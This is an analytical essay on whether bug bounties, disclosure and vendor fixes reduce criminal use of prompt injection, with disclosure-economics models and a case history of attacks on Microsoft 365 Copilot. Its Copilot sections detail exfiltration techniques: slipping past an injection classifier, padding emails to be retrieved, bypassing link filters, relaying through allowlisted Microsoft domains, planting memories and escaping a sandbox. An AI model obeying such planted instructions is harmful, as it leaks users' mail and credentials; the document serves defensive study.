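# Do security researchers, bug bounties and vendor fixes slow criminal use of prompt injection?

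## Prompt injection and the path from report to fix

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the model will process, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows the instruction. The term dates from 2022, and security researchers have since demonstrated the attack against products from most of the large AI vendors. Usually the researchers report the flaw privately and the vendor fixes it, with no sign that criminals had already used it. Whether this process leaves criminals less time to use such flaws depends on what a fix removes, which in turn depends on how the attack works.

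### How an email becomes an instruction

In a hypothetical case, Dana, who manages rental flats, asks the AI assistant in her email program to summarise her unread mail. The model has no copy of her mailbox, so the software around it assembles an input from the vendor's standing instructions, Dana's request and the text of the unread messages, fetched from the mail server, in that order. Labels mark where each part begins. The model receives the input as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it handles text, and generates its reply by continuing that sequence.

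One of the messages comes from a stranger and looks like a quotation for boiler repairs. Below the prices, in white type on a white background, are instructions for the assistant to find a tenant's bank details in an older message and end its summary with a picture whose web address contains them. If the model complies, Dana's device requests the picture from the attacker's server when it displays the summary. That request includes the bank details, which the attacker can then read in the server's log.

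Dana didn't click on anything, so this is a zero-click attack. It is also an *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in a document and the attacker never had access to the assistant. The hidden paragraph is the payload, and the picture's address is the exfiltration channel, the route by which the data leaves.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, explains the problem in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. A model may therefore obey instructions in a boiler quotation.

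The labels help less than one might expect. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured inside several models which speaker a passage seemed to come from, and found that the text's style counted for more than its label. If a command on a web page sounds like a user, the model represents it internally as it does real user text. They then forged passages in the style of a model's own reasoning and inserted them into prompts and tool outputs. Against leading models, attacks succeeded 60% of the time with the forged passages and almost never without them. The degree of role confusion, measured before the model produced its first token, also predicted whether an attack would work.

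An attacker can use a hidden instruction to steal Dana's data only if her assistant has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." Dana's assistant meets all three conditions because it can read her mailbox, it processes a stranger's email, and it can load a picture from any server. Removing any one of them would prevent this theft. The trifecta covers only theft. An assistant that cannot send data out could still follow a hidden instruction to delete mail or write a false summary.

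### Why no complete fix is known

SQL injection, an older kind of attack, exploits the same kind of confusion. A website with a search box puts what a visitor types into a command in SQL, the language of databases. If the site's developer was careless, a visitor can type text that the database runs as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the structure of the command in advance and leave a slot for the visitor's text. The database always treats whatever is in the slot as data.

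In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, David C argues that it would be a dangerous mistake to expect the cure for SQL injection to work for prompt injection. A database can separate the commands it executes from the data it stores, but a language model only predicts the next token and makes no such distinction. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so he considers it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the problem.

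David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged component into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only make the trick rarer and limit its consequences.

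According to the same essay, SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and attackers now seldom find it in websites. David C attributes this decline to a decade of breaches that pushed developers towards better defaults and methods. Repairing one website at a time would hardly have been enough.

Still, the next-token argument proves less than it seems to. One could imagine training that taught a model to tell instructions from data almost perfectly, even though both arrive as tokens. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to close that gap with a proof. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one piece of a model's internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

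P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It runs from 0, when they are indistinguishable, to 1, when they never overlap. A TV of 0.98 leaves an error of 1%, and only a TV of exactly 1 leaves none.

The overlap is certain for single words, because "you" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it appears in a command or an invoice. Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap also exists in the later internal states, from which the model chooses its actions, and they defend this assumption by pointing to attacks that work. The proof is therefore a good reason not to promise perfect prevention inside the model, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

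The practical exception is a policy engine, a separate program that decides which tools the model may use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. Ordinary language has no grammar that would let a developer set the structure of a prompt before adding untrusted text, as is possible with a SQL query, so instructions and data have to be separated outside the model.

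*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public contest to hijack 13 leading models. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 worked. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded both.

For each model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of working payloads. But the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so two wordings of one idea counted as two successes, and the trend is better evidence that rewording an attack is easy than that new ideas are plentiful. Participants could also see the conversation they were attacking, which a criminal usually cannot, and Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound.

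The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a partner in the research, reported in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models. It also noted that attacks which worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, so an attack that one vendor has blocked may still work on another vendor's models.

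In May 2026 six security agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They expect input controls to "partially mitigate" the common risks, and they advise organisations to use AI agents (systems that act by themselves) only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later research supports this caution. *SoK* (2026), a research survey from October, reports broad agreement that prompt injection is "not solvable, only containable". In November, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that even the most robust models it tested were still vulnerable to the strongest attacks.

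### Three ways to repair Dana's assistant

If nobody can repair the confusion itself, vendors have to repair something near it. Dana's vendor has three options.

A **payload fix** targets the wording of an attack. For example, the vendor adds a filter that catches emails with paragraphs like the one in the boiler quotation. The filter stops that email and close copies of it, but does little against an attacker who rephrases the paragraph, translates it or splits it across two messages. A payload changed in this way, or a different route to the same effect, is called a variant. David C warns against this kind of blocklist because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

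A **channel fix** blocks a route by which data can leave. For example, the vendor stops summaries from loading pictures from unknown servers. The wording of the hidden paragraph then doesn't matter, because the picture never loads even if the model obeys. This is the most common fix. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, from ChatGPT to Slack, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by restricting the route out. The security researcher Johann Rehberger explains why in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, saying that outside communication is the only one of the trifecta's three conditions on which a vendor can realistically enforce limits. An assistant that can't read mail is no use to Dana. But blocking pictures leaves other routes open, since the bank details can also leave through a link that Dana clicks or any other tool that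 contacts a server.

A **permission fix** limits what the assistant may do. While a stranger's email is in the assistant's input, the vendor's software blocks the search tool or makes the assistant ask Dana before it opens older messages. David C cites a simple rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger has no right to search Dana's mailbox, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to search it either. This fix still works when an attacker rewords the injection or changes its route. However, it reduces the assistant's usefulness the most, since Dana may well want the assistant to compare the new quotation with last year's.

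Permission checks are also ordinary code, and they have ordinary bugs. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a public list of flaws of this type, includes one in an Amazon toolkit for building agents. The toolkit required human consent before an agent ran program code, but until version 0.8.5 a crafted prompt could bypass that requirement. Programmers can at least find this kind of bug and fix it permanently.

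### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher is the first to notice that Dana's assistant loads outside pictures. In the *discovery* step, the researcher makes the attack work between test accounts they own. They then send the vendor a *private report*. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher keeps quiet until the vendor has a fix or an agreed delay has run out. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope.

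The vendor's staff start with *triage*, deciding whether the report describes a security flaw and how urgent it is. The next stage is *reproduction*, in which an engineer tries to get the same result. This can be awkward with a language model because the same email may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The vendor's developers then choose and write a *repair*, which reaches users in a *release*. In an *advisory*, the vendor tells customers what was wrong and what they need to do. The advisory often includes a CVE, a public identifier that security teams and their scanning software use to track the flaw. The last stage is *publication*, when the researcher explains the attack in full.

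Microsoft took 140 days to finish fixing one flaw in an assistant after it was reported, according to Rehberger's dates. The flaw was reported on 16 October 2025. On 12 November Microsoft confirmed that it could reproduce the attack, and on 17 December it awarded the bounty. The fix began to reach users on 25 February 2026 and was complete on 5 March.

The stages do not always come in this order. Context7 is a service that supplies programming documentation to coding agents, which are AI systems that read a code repository and can run commands or change files. According to GCVE, a prompt injection flaw in Context7 became public on 5 March 2026, and the CVE record followed on 18 August. For more than five months, security teams that track flaws by CVE number had no CVE record to find.

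How a fix reaches customers depends on the product. Dana's assistant, like Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a hosted service, so the vendor can apply a server-side fix, which means repairing the assistant on its own servers without customers having to do anything. Users of installed software get a fix only when they update. In October 2026 GitLab, which makes a software development platform, announced a flaw that could let one user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and have commands run under other users' names. A GitLab employee had found it. The remedy in the CVE record is to upgrade to version 19.2.8, 19.3.5, 19.4.2 or later, and organisations that delayed the upgrade remained exposed to a publicly known flaw.

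Some combinations of tools have no vendor who could fix them. Willison points out that users who connect an assistant to tools from several vendors can create the trifecta themselves, even when each tool works as intended.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time from when an attacker could first use a flaw until a fix protects the affected users. Suppose attackers could first use a flaw in Dana's assistant on 3 March 2026, when the vendor switched on pictures in summaries. A researcher reported the flaw on 12 April, the vendor completed the server-side fix on 9 June, and the researcher published on 23 June. Dana's window lasted 98 days. The vendor did not know about the flaw for the first 40, so a faster response could have shortened only the other 58.

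If the assistant is instead a program on Dana's office computer, the same fix is ready to download on 9 June, but her firm doesn't install it until 1 August. The window grows to 151 days, and any criminal can read the researcher's explanation during the last 39 of them.

Criminals do not necessarily exploit a flaw before it is fixed. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports on the August 2026 risk list from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because defenders work hard, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals had easier ways to steal or if victims never noticed the attacks.

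A harder problem with the 98 days is that they cover only the picture flaw, and a criminal may have other routes to the same data. Suppose a second researcher finds on 30 June that the assistant also fetches previews of web links, that a preview's address can carry bank details as easily as a picture's, and that previews have also been running since 3 March. The picture flaw was still closed on 9 June, but a criminal who already knew about previews lost nothing that day, and one who knew only about pictures lost just the time it takes to find the previews. If few such routes exist, each repair brings the vendor closer to closing them all, which is the hopeful case in models of when finding flaws is worthwhile. If there are always more, the vendor can keep making repairs while Dana's bank details stay within reach. Assessing a real repair therefore means finding out whether it ended the attacker's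 opportunity or closed only one route.

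## When finding and fixing flaws reduces attacks

Security specialists debated the question about Dana's assistant in the early 2000s, when it concerned ordinary software. They disagreed about whether looking for flaws made anyone safer, and the answer depended largely on how many flaws were left after each repair.

### Rescorla's argument

Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from 2004, started from the observation that a flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it. Suppose a researcher finds one and reports it. The vendor releases a fix and an advisory on the same day, and attackers who read the advisory go after everyone who hasn't updated. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet and no criminal ever finds the flaw, it costs nothing. If a criminal does find it, users suffer a period of secret attacks, at a cost of C_priv, and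 then the same public attacks once the flaw comes to light. Reporting therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that a criminal would have found the same flaw. This is a demanding condition. If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that flaw hunters were using up the supply. Each release of a program contains a fixed number of flaws, so people should find fewer each year if the supply is running down. He traced 1,391 flaws from a US government database to the earliest release that contained them, and followed four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, from their release onwards. He found no reliable decline in any of them. When he pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate a decline, he estimated that the supply halved about every 2.5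 years, but the data were also consistent with no decline.

If the supply of flaws is effectively infinite, a criminal has almost no chance of finding the same flaw as a researcher, and publishing it only adds attacks. Rescorla didn't believe the chance was literally zero, because people do sometimes find the same flaw twice. He thought it more likely that a few obvious flaws are found repeatedly while the large pool of other flaws hardly shrinks.

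If the decline is slow, the argument against reporting is much weaker. For this case, Rescorla assumed that every flaw comes out eventually, so reporting one makes the harm happen sooner. If people discount future harm by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile as long as discovery by a criminal is about 12% more damaging than discovery by a researcher. Rescorla doubted that the difference is that large, since heavy use of a secret flaw soon alerts administrators. That is less reassuring in Dana's case, because the summary looks normal while her device sends off the bank details.

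His estimate also assumed that flaws are found in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon (2004) objected on a cryptography mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question that hadn't been studied enough.

He limited his argument to new instances of known kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. Prompt injection was a new kind in 2022, but a report that one more assistant loads external images describes another instance of a known kind, the sort of find he had doubts about.

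### Whether the supply runs down

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter responded to Rescorla with more accurate dates for when flaws entered the code. They got these dates from the public record of code changes to OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. Over 7.5 years and 15 versions, they counted 140 flaws, 87 of which were already in the earliest version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end.

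So the supply of flaws can run down, but it did so slowly, as the median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were looking, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so some of the fall may be due to waning interest.

OpenBSD was also a favourable case. At least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the first, which gave repairs time to add up. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the record to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. A vendor that keeps adding tools to an assistant has a smaller stable base in which repairs can add up.

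### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure rediscovery directly. For the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data from a private group on more than 200 exploits for zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and survived for 6.9 years on average. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

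Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a higher rate. Of 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate ranged from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Ozment (2005) had earlier estimated a rate of just under 8%, using Microsoft bulletins that credited more than one finder.

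Much of the gap comes from whom the researchers compared. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of working exploits with what the public later found, and the two groups may have been looking for different flaws with different methods. Herr and colleagues compared people who all reported to the same vendor, and counted Google's own fuzzer, a program that feeds junk data to software until it crashes, as one of the finders. Parties who search the same code with similar tools will find the same flaws more often.

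A rediscovery rate also means little without a stated period, since the RAND figure ranges from under 1% to 40% depending on the interval. Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the vendor released a fix, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. A vendor that takes longer to fix flaws will therefore seem to have more rediscovery.

Neither study observed criminals, who don't file reports. Partly for this reason, Herr and colleagues think their method probably underestimates overlap. Ablon and Bogart add that overlap may be low because flaws are very hard to find, or because there are so many that two searchers rarely find the same one. In the second case, an attacker who loses one flaw can usually find another.

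Both sets of numbers are now out of date for ordinary code. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau as saying that the Linux kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day. Tarreau says the list also gets daily duplicates from different finders, which never happened before. Clemens Lang (2026) of the software company Red Hat describes several groups independently using language models to find the same flaw while the first report is still confidential. If researchers find the same flaws this often, criminals with the same models can presumably find many of them too.

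A researcher who reports a flaw has usually not prevented a crime that was about to happen, because attackers exploit few of the flaws that are found. In the security firm VulnCheck's count for the first half of 2026, 14 of the 1,061 flaws traced to AI-assisted discovery (1.3%) had confirmed exploitation, about the same rate as for flaws in general (Joos, 2026, *AI finds plenty of security flaws*). The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed.

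### Putting the two sides in one formula

Rescorla's comparison can be turned into a simple balance:

B = p × H − D

B is the net benefit of finding, fixing and publishing a flaw. It depends on p, the chance that criminals would have found and used the flaw on their own; H, the harm the fix prevents in that case; and D, the harm publication adds by telling criminals about the flaw before users are protected.

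The following numbers are invented. Dana's assistant has 50,000 users. Criminals who found the picture flaw themselves would rob 2% of those users, so H is 1,000 mailboxes. There is a 10% chance that criminals would have found and used the flaw, so the expected saving is 100 mailboxes.

If the assistant is a hosted service, the vendor fixes it for everyone on 9 June, before the researcher publishes the flaw on 23 June. No users are still vulnerable to the flaw by then, so D is zero and B is 100 mailboxes.

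Suppose it is an installed program and 30% of users have not updated by 23 June. That leaves 15,000 people exposed to any criminal who reads the explanation. If 1% of them lose their mailboxes before they update, D is 150 and B is −50, so on these assumptions the researcher's work has made things worse.

| Invented case | p × H | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100 | 0 | +100 |
| Installed, 30% not updated | 100 | 150 | −50 |
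| Installed, 10% not updated | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| Installed, 30% not updated, p doubled to 20% | 200 | 150 | +50 |

With p at 10%, the installed product breaks even when 20% of users have not updated. The table makes installed software look slightly better than it should, because people who don't update also miss the protection included in H. The last row shows that keeping a flaw quiet helps less when criminals are more likely to find it anyway, which is why the rise in duplicate reports matters.

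Rescorla agreed that looking for flaws might be worthwhile if the vendor of an installed program fixed them without telling anyone, but he also mentioned persistent rumours that attackers take updates apart to see what has changed. Users of a hosted assistant never receive the repaired code, so attackers have no update to take apart, and much of his objection doesn't apply to hosted AI products.

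Even there, D may not be quite zero, since criminals may be able to reuse a published attack against another vendor's product. But publication can also prompt that vendor to check its own product, a benefit the formula leaves out.

### When the next payload takes an hour

The calculation so far treats the picture flaw as the criminals' only way in. Many people think about ordinary code in a similar way. In *The zero-days are numbered*, a post from April 2026, Mozilla announced fixes for 271 flaws that an AI model had found in Firefox and concluded that "the defects are finite". That is a reasonable claim for a given version of a browser, because its code has a fixed length and a fixed number of mistakes.

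A hidden instruction can be reworded without limit, and participants in the public contest to hijack leading models showed no sign of running out of wordings. Exploits for ordinary software are harder to replace, and an attacker who loses one loses weeks of work. Ablon and Bogart found that exploit developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

An endless supply of payloads also changes the meaning of p. There is practically no chance that a criminal will write the researcher's exact paragraph, but the chance that a determined criminal will write some paragraph that works may be close to one. A vendor that blocks the researcher's paragraph therefore doesn't stop the one a criminal would use.

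H then depends on how long the fix holds an attacker up:

H = h × T

Here h is the harm a working attack does per day, and T is the number of days until the attacker has another one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a criminal works eight hours a day and already takes ten mailboxes a day from users of the hosted assistant. If the criminal needs one hour to rewrite the attack after a payload fix, T is an eighth of a working day, and the fix saves about one mailbox.

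Suppose the vendor stops summaries from loading outside pictures. Every payload that relied on a picture fails at once, including any the criminal has saved. If the criminal needs 80 hours to find another way to get data out, T is ten working days and, at ten mailboxes a day, the fix spares 100 mailboxes. The first calculation put H at 1,000, and the fix would have to hold for 100 days to spare that many.

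The delay can also deter a criminal entirely. If the criminal values an hour at £30 and expects to make £2,000 from Dana's fellow users, an hour of rewriting costs little by comparison. Eighty hours of searching would cost £2,400, more than the scheme would bring in. The search would still be worthwhile against a larger product where the same route might yield £50,000, so a channel fix that protects a small vendor's customers may not protect a large vendor's.

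These gains mostly disappear if another route is already known. If someone has published the link-preview trick and the criminal needs only two hours to adapt it, the channel fix spares two or three mailboxes, hardly more than the payload fix did. A permission fix would still work unless the criminal found a bug in the permission check.

Unlike attack wordings, the routes by which data can leave an assistant are features that somebody built, such as pictures, previews and tools that contact a server, so a vendor can list them and close them one by one. The OpenBSD result therefore offers some hope that these repairs add up, provided the vendor closes routes faster than it adds new ones.

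### Four things to measure

Nobody can determine p from the record of a single flaw, because a criminal who finds one doesn't announce it. The other parts of the calculation leave evidence, often dated, and four measurements based on it can help us judge a real case.

The *time from report to fix* is the part of the exposure window that a faster vendor could have shortened. In Dana's case, it was 58 of the 98 days. For a hosted service, the count should run until the fix has reached every user. The Microsoft flaw took 140 days by that count, but would have taken 132 if the count had stopped when the rollout began.

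The kind of fix indicates how much work an attacker has to redo. Speed alone can be misleading, because a vendor that takes three days to block a particular malicious paragraph may achieve less than one that takes three months to close the channel the attack relies on. Vendors don't always describe their fixes, so a later bypass is sometimes the best evidence of what a fix covered.

The closest available stand-in for T is the *time to the next working variant*, measured from the completed fix to the day somebody publicly shows that a changed payload or route achieves the same effect. A short gap is good evidence that the fix achieved little, but a long one may only mean that nobody looked. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem with their falling count. Criminals may also have found a variant earlier and kept it secret, so the public date is only the latest date by which one existed.

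Finally, D depends mostly on the *share of users reached* with a fix by the day of publication. That share can be far lower for an installed coding agent than for a hosted assistant. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed with Mozilla that AI bug-finding favours defenders, but only if they can get patches to users quickly.

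## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated repairs to one assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and it can read an employee's mail, chats and files. Microsoft hosts the service, so customers don't have to install fixes themselves. This makes it easier to see whether successive repairs make the product harder to attack. Between February 2024 and August 2026, outside researchers reported at least seven ways to get data out of it, and Microsoft fixed all seven.

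More than 80 Microsoft products are called Copilot. The consumer Copilot at copilot.microsoft.com is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It has different tools and its own flaws, and a repair to one may not protect the other.

### Data theft through image addresses

The trick in Dana's boiler quotation, a picture whose address contains stolen data, goes back to 2023, when Rehberger reported it to Microsoft as a flaw in Bing Chat, the company's search chatbot. By his account on Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address it, and the vendors of Claude, Bard, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT soon followed. Research on one product thus led to repairs in several others, a benefit that a count of one vendor's fixes would not include. But each vendor had to make its own repair, and Rehberger still ranks the flaw among the most common in AI applications.

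An attacker who can't get an image to load can try to get the user to click a link instead. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon closed a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links. This channel fix is thorough, but it also removes harmless links.

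### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed no click from the user. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that the team had spent about three months reverse engineering the assistant. They named the attack EchoLeak, and its public identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

The attack begins with an email, which can come from any outside address. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier, a model trained to spot injected instructions. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the team got past the classifier by addressing the instructions to the employee who received the email. The text never mentioned Copilot or AI, so it looked like ordinary office correspondence.

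Copilot then has to retrieve the email. For each question, it looks for passages related to what the employee asked and adds those to the model's input, rather than the whole mailbox, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Copilot would seldom retrieve an email on a single subject, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that posed as a set of guides to staff matters such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions under each heading. An employee who asked about parental leave could then cause Copilot to add the attacker's text to the model's input.

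The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its input and put it in a web address. Copilot's output filter removed links to outside sites only if they used the most common notation in Markdown, the formatting code in which chatbots write their answers. The filter missed links in a second Markdown notation, which keeps the address apart from the link text. It also missed pictures in that notation, and browsers load pictures automatically.

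Another obstacle was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, a list of domains from which the browser may load pictures. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft domains were, so the team searched those for a service that would fetch an outside address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a preview service in Teams that needed no invitation. The browser asked Teams for the picture, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data. The email also contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention it as a source, so the employee saw at most a broken image.

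*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repair work to April 2025, the full server-side fix to May and publication to 11 June. It calls the repairs emergency patches, but on its own timeline customers remained exposed for three to five months after the flaw was reported. Publication added little danger for Copilot's users because they all already had the fix.

Less is known about what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now strips the second link notation and embedded pictures from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to stop the assistant from using outside messages in certain contexts. The first change filters the form of the attacker's text, so it is closer to a payload fix than a channel fix. The second is an optional permission fix.

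Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. That is a fair description of the picture trick, but EchoLeak's newer idea was to use one of Microsoft's own services as a relay, and this still worked after the repair. Ravia's article reproduces the full list of permitted domains, which includes every address under bing.com, and two later attacks went through Bing.

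### A font request and a memory without a log

In September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could now display web page code as a finished page inside the chat. Microsoft had removed image tags from these pages to prevent abuse. Rehberger asked Copilot to write a page that tried to load outside content in as many ways as possible, and found that style sheets, which control a page's appearance, could still fetch background pictures. The list of permitted domains blocked some of those requests, but the list was looser for fonts, and a font's address can carry the contents of an email as easily as a picture's address can.

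The preview didn't open by default, but Copilot would show it if the payload asked. In one demonstration, the victim opened a shared Word document and typed "hi there". Copilot searched the mailbox for a particular email and sent its contents to Rehberger's server as part of a font request. The same attack worked in the desktop and web versions of Word and in Excel.

Microsoft took 140 days to fix this flaw, CVE-2026-24299. Rehberger reported it within weeks of noticing the feature, so most of the known exposure came after his report. He also found that the permitted domains varied with the application Copilot was running in, and that some entries contained what looked like employees' user names. He concluded that nobody was controlling the lists tightly enough for customers to rely on them.

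Another of his reports showed that text in a document could add or delete Copilot's memories, which are facts it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. In his demonstration, a biography of Albert Einstein contained a hidden instruction that took effect when the user answered a harmless question at the end of Copilot's summary. From then on, whenever the user pasted a password into any conversation, Copilot leaked it through the font route.

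Microsoft reported the memory part fixed on 6 December 2025, 89 days before it finished closing the font route. Rehberger suspects that Microsoft trained the model to resist such text and blocked suspicious content, so this may have been a payload fix.

Microsoft had switched memory on by default. According to its documentation as of 13 April 2026, changes to memory were not recorded in Purview, where customers keep their audit logs. Users saw a small "Memory updated" notice, but security teams had no audit log that would show whether anyone had planted memories before December. The absence of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

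### Bing as a relay, twice

SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis made public in June 2026, started with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot's enterprise search with a query already filled in, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how one click could make Copilot look up an email and put its subject line in an image's address. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes that are still valid.

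Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any page code in an answer into plain text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture. The request went to Bing, which the content security policy allowed. Bing's image search accepts a picture's address and fetches the picture for analysis, so Bing's servers delivered the subject line to the attacker.

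Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and repaired it on its own servers, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Varonis published the details only days after the patch (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*). Neither account includes the date the flaw was reported, so how long the repair took is unknown.

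By then the EchoLeak team had moved to Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Between 29 July and 20 August 2026 the team, now called Cato AI Labs, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) published them in *ReLeak* on 3 December. All three begin as EchoLeak did, with an outside email that Copilot retrieves while answering an ordinary question, but they differ in how the data gets out.

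One attack again used a picture and Bing. Antipov (2026) points out in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click, while ReLeak needed none. In another attack, Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen data in its address. Microsoft's servers process stored files in the background, and in Cato's tests they followed the link between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file.

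The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs for tasks such as calculations. It runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, has no network traffic in or out. Cato's researchers got around the restriction and had the program send the data directly to an outside server. Lahav (2026) had announced another escape on 6 August in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*. The team at Rubrik Zero Labs used a malicious document to break out of the sandbox, and could then send prompts to the victim's Copilot and read the answers.

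Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) dates the repairs to 17 September for the code interpreter, 11 November for the saved files and 15 November for the Bing picture. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) says the repairs closed the three exits, which would make them channel fixes. Two of the three CVE records were still empty when Cato published, but customers had nothing to install.

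### Consumer Copilot

Varonis had used the prefilled link before, in its Reprompt attack, which took data from the consumer Copilot with one click. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler writes that the team was surprised the technique also worked in the enterprise product, where they had expected stronger safeguards.

CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) is another Varonis attack on the consumer product. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that the researchers found it largely by talking to the assistant. When Copilot refused a request, it explained why, and the researchers used each explanation to plan the next attempt. The resulting link ran a prompt as soon as somebody clicked it. If the victim had connected Gmail or Google Drive to Copilot, the prompt could search those too.

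CoSnitch also included a web page that planted instructions in Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page. The instructions remained after the user changed their password. Rehberger had already shown that an uploaded file could write to the consumer product's memory, and Microsoft reported that flaw fixed on 6 December 2025. Varonis reported CoSnitch the same month, but Microsoft didn't fix it until mid-August 2026. So the fix for uploaded files either didn't cover web pages or came too late to affect what Varonis found.

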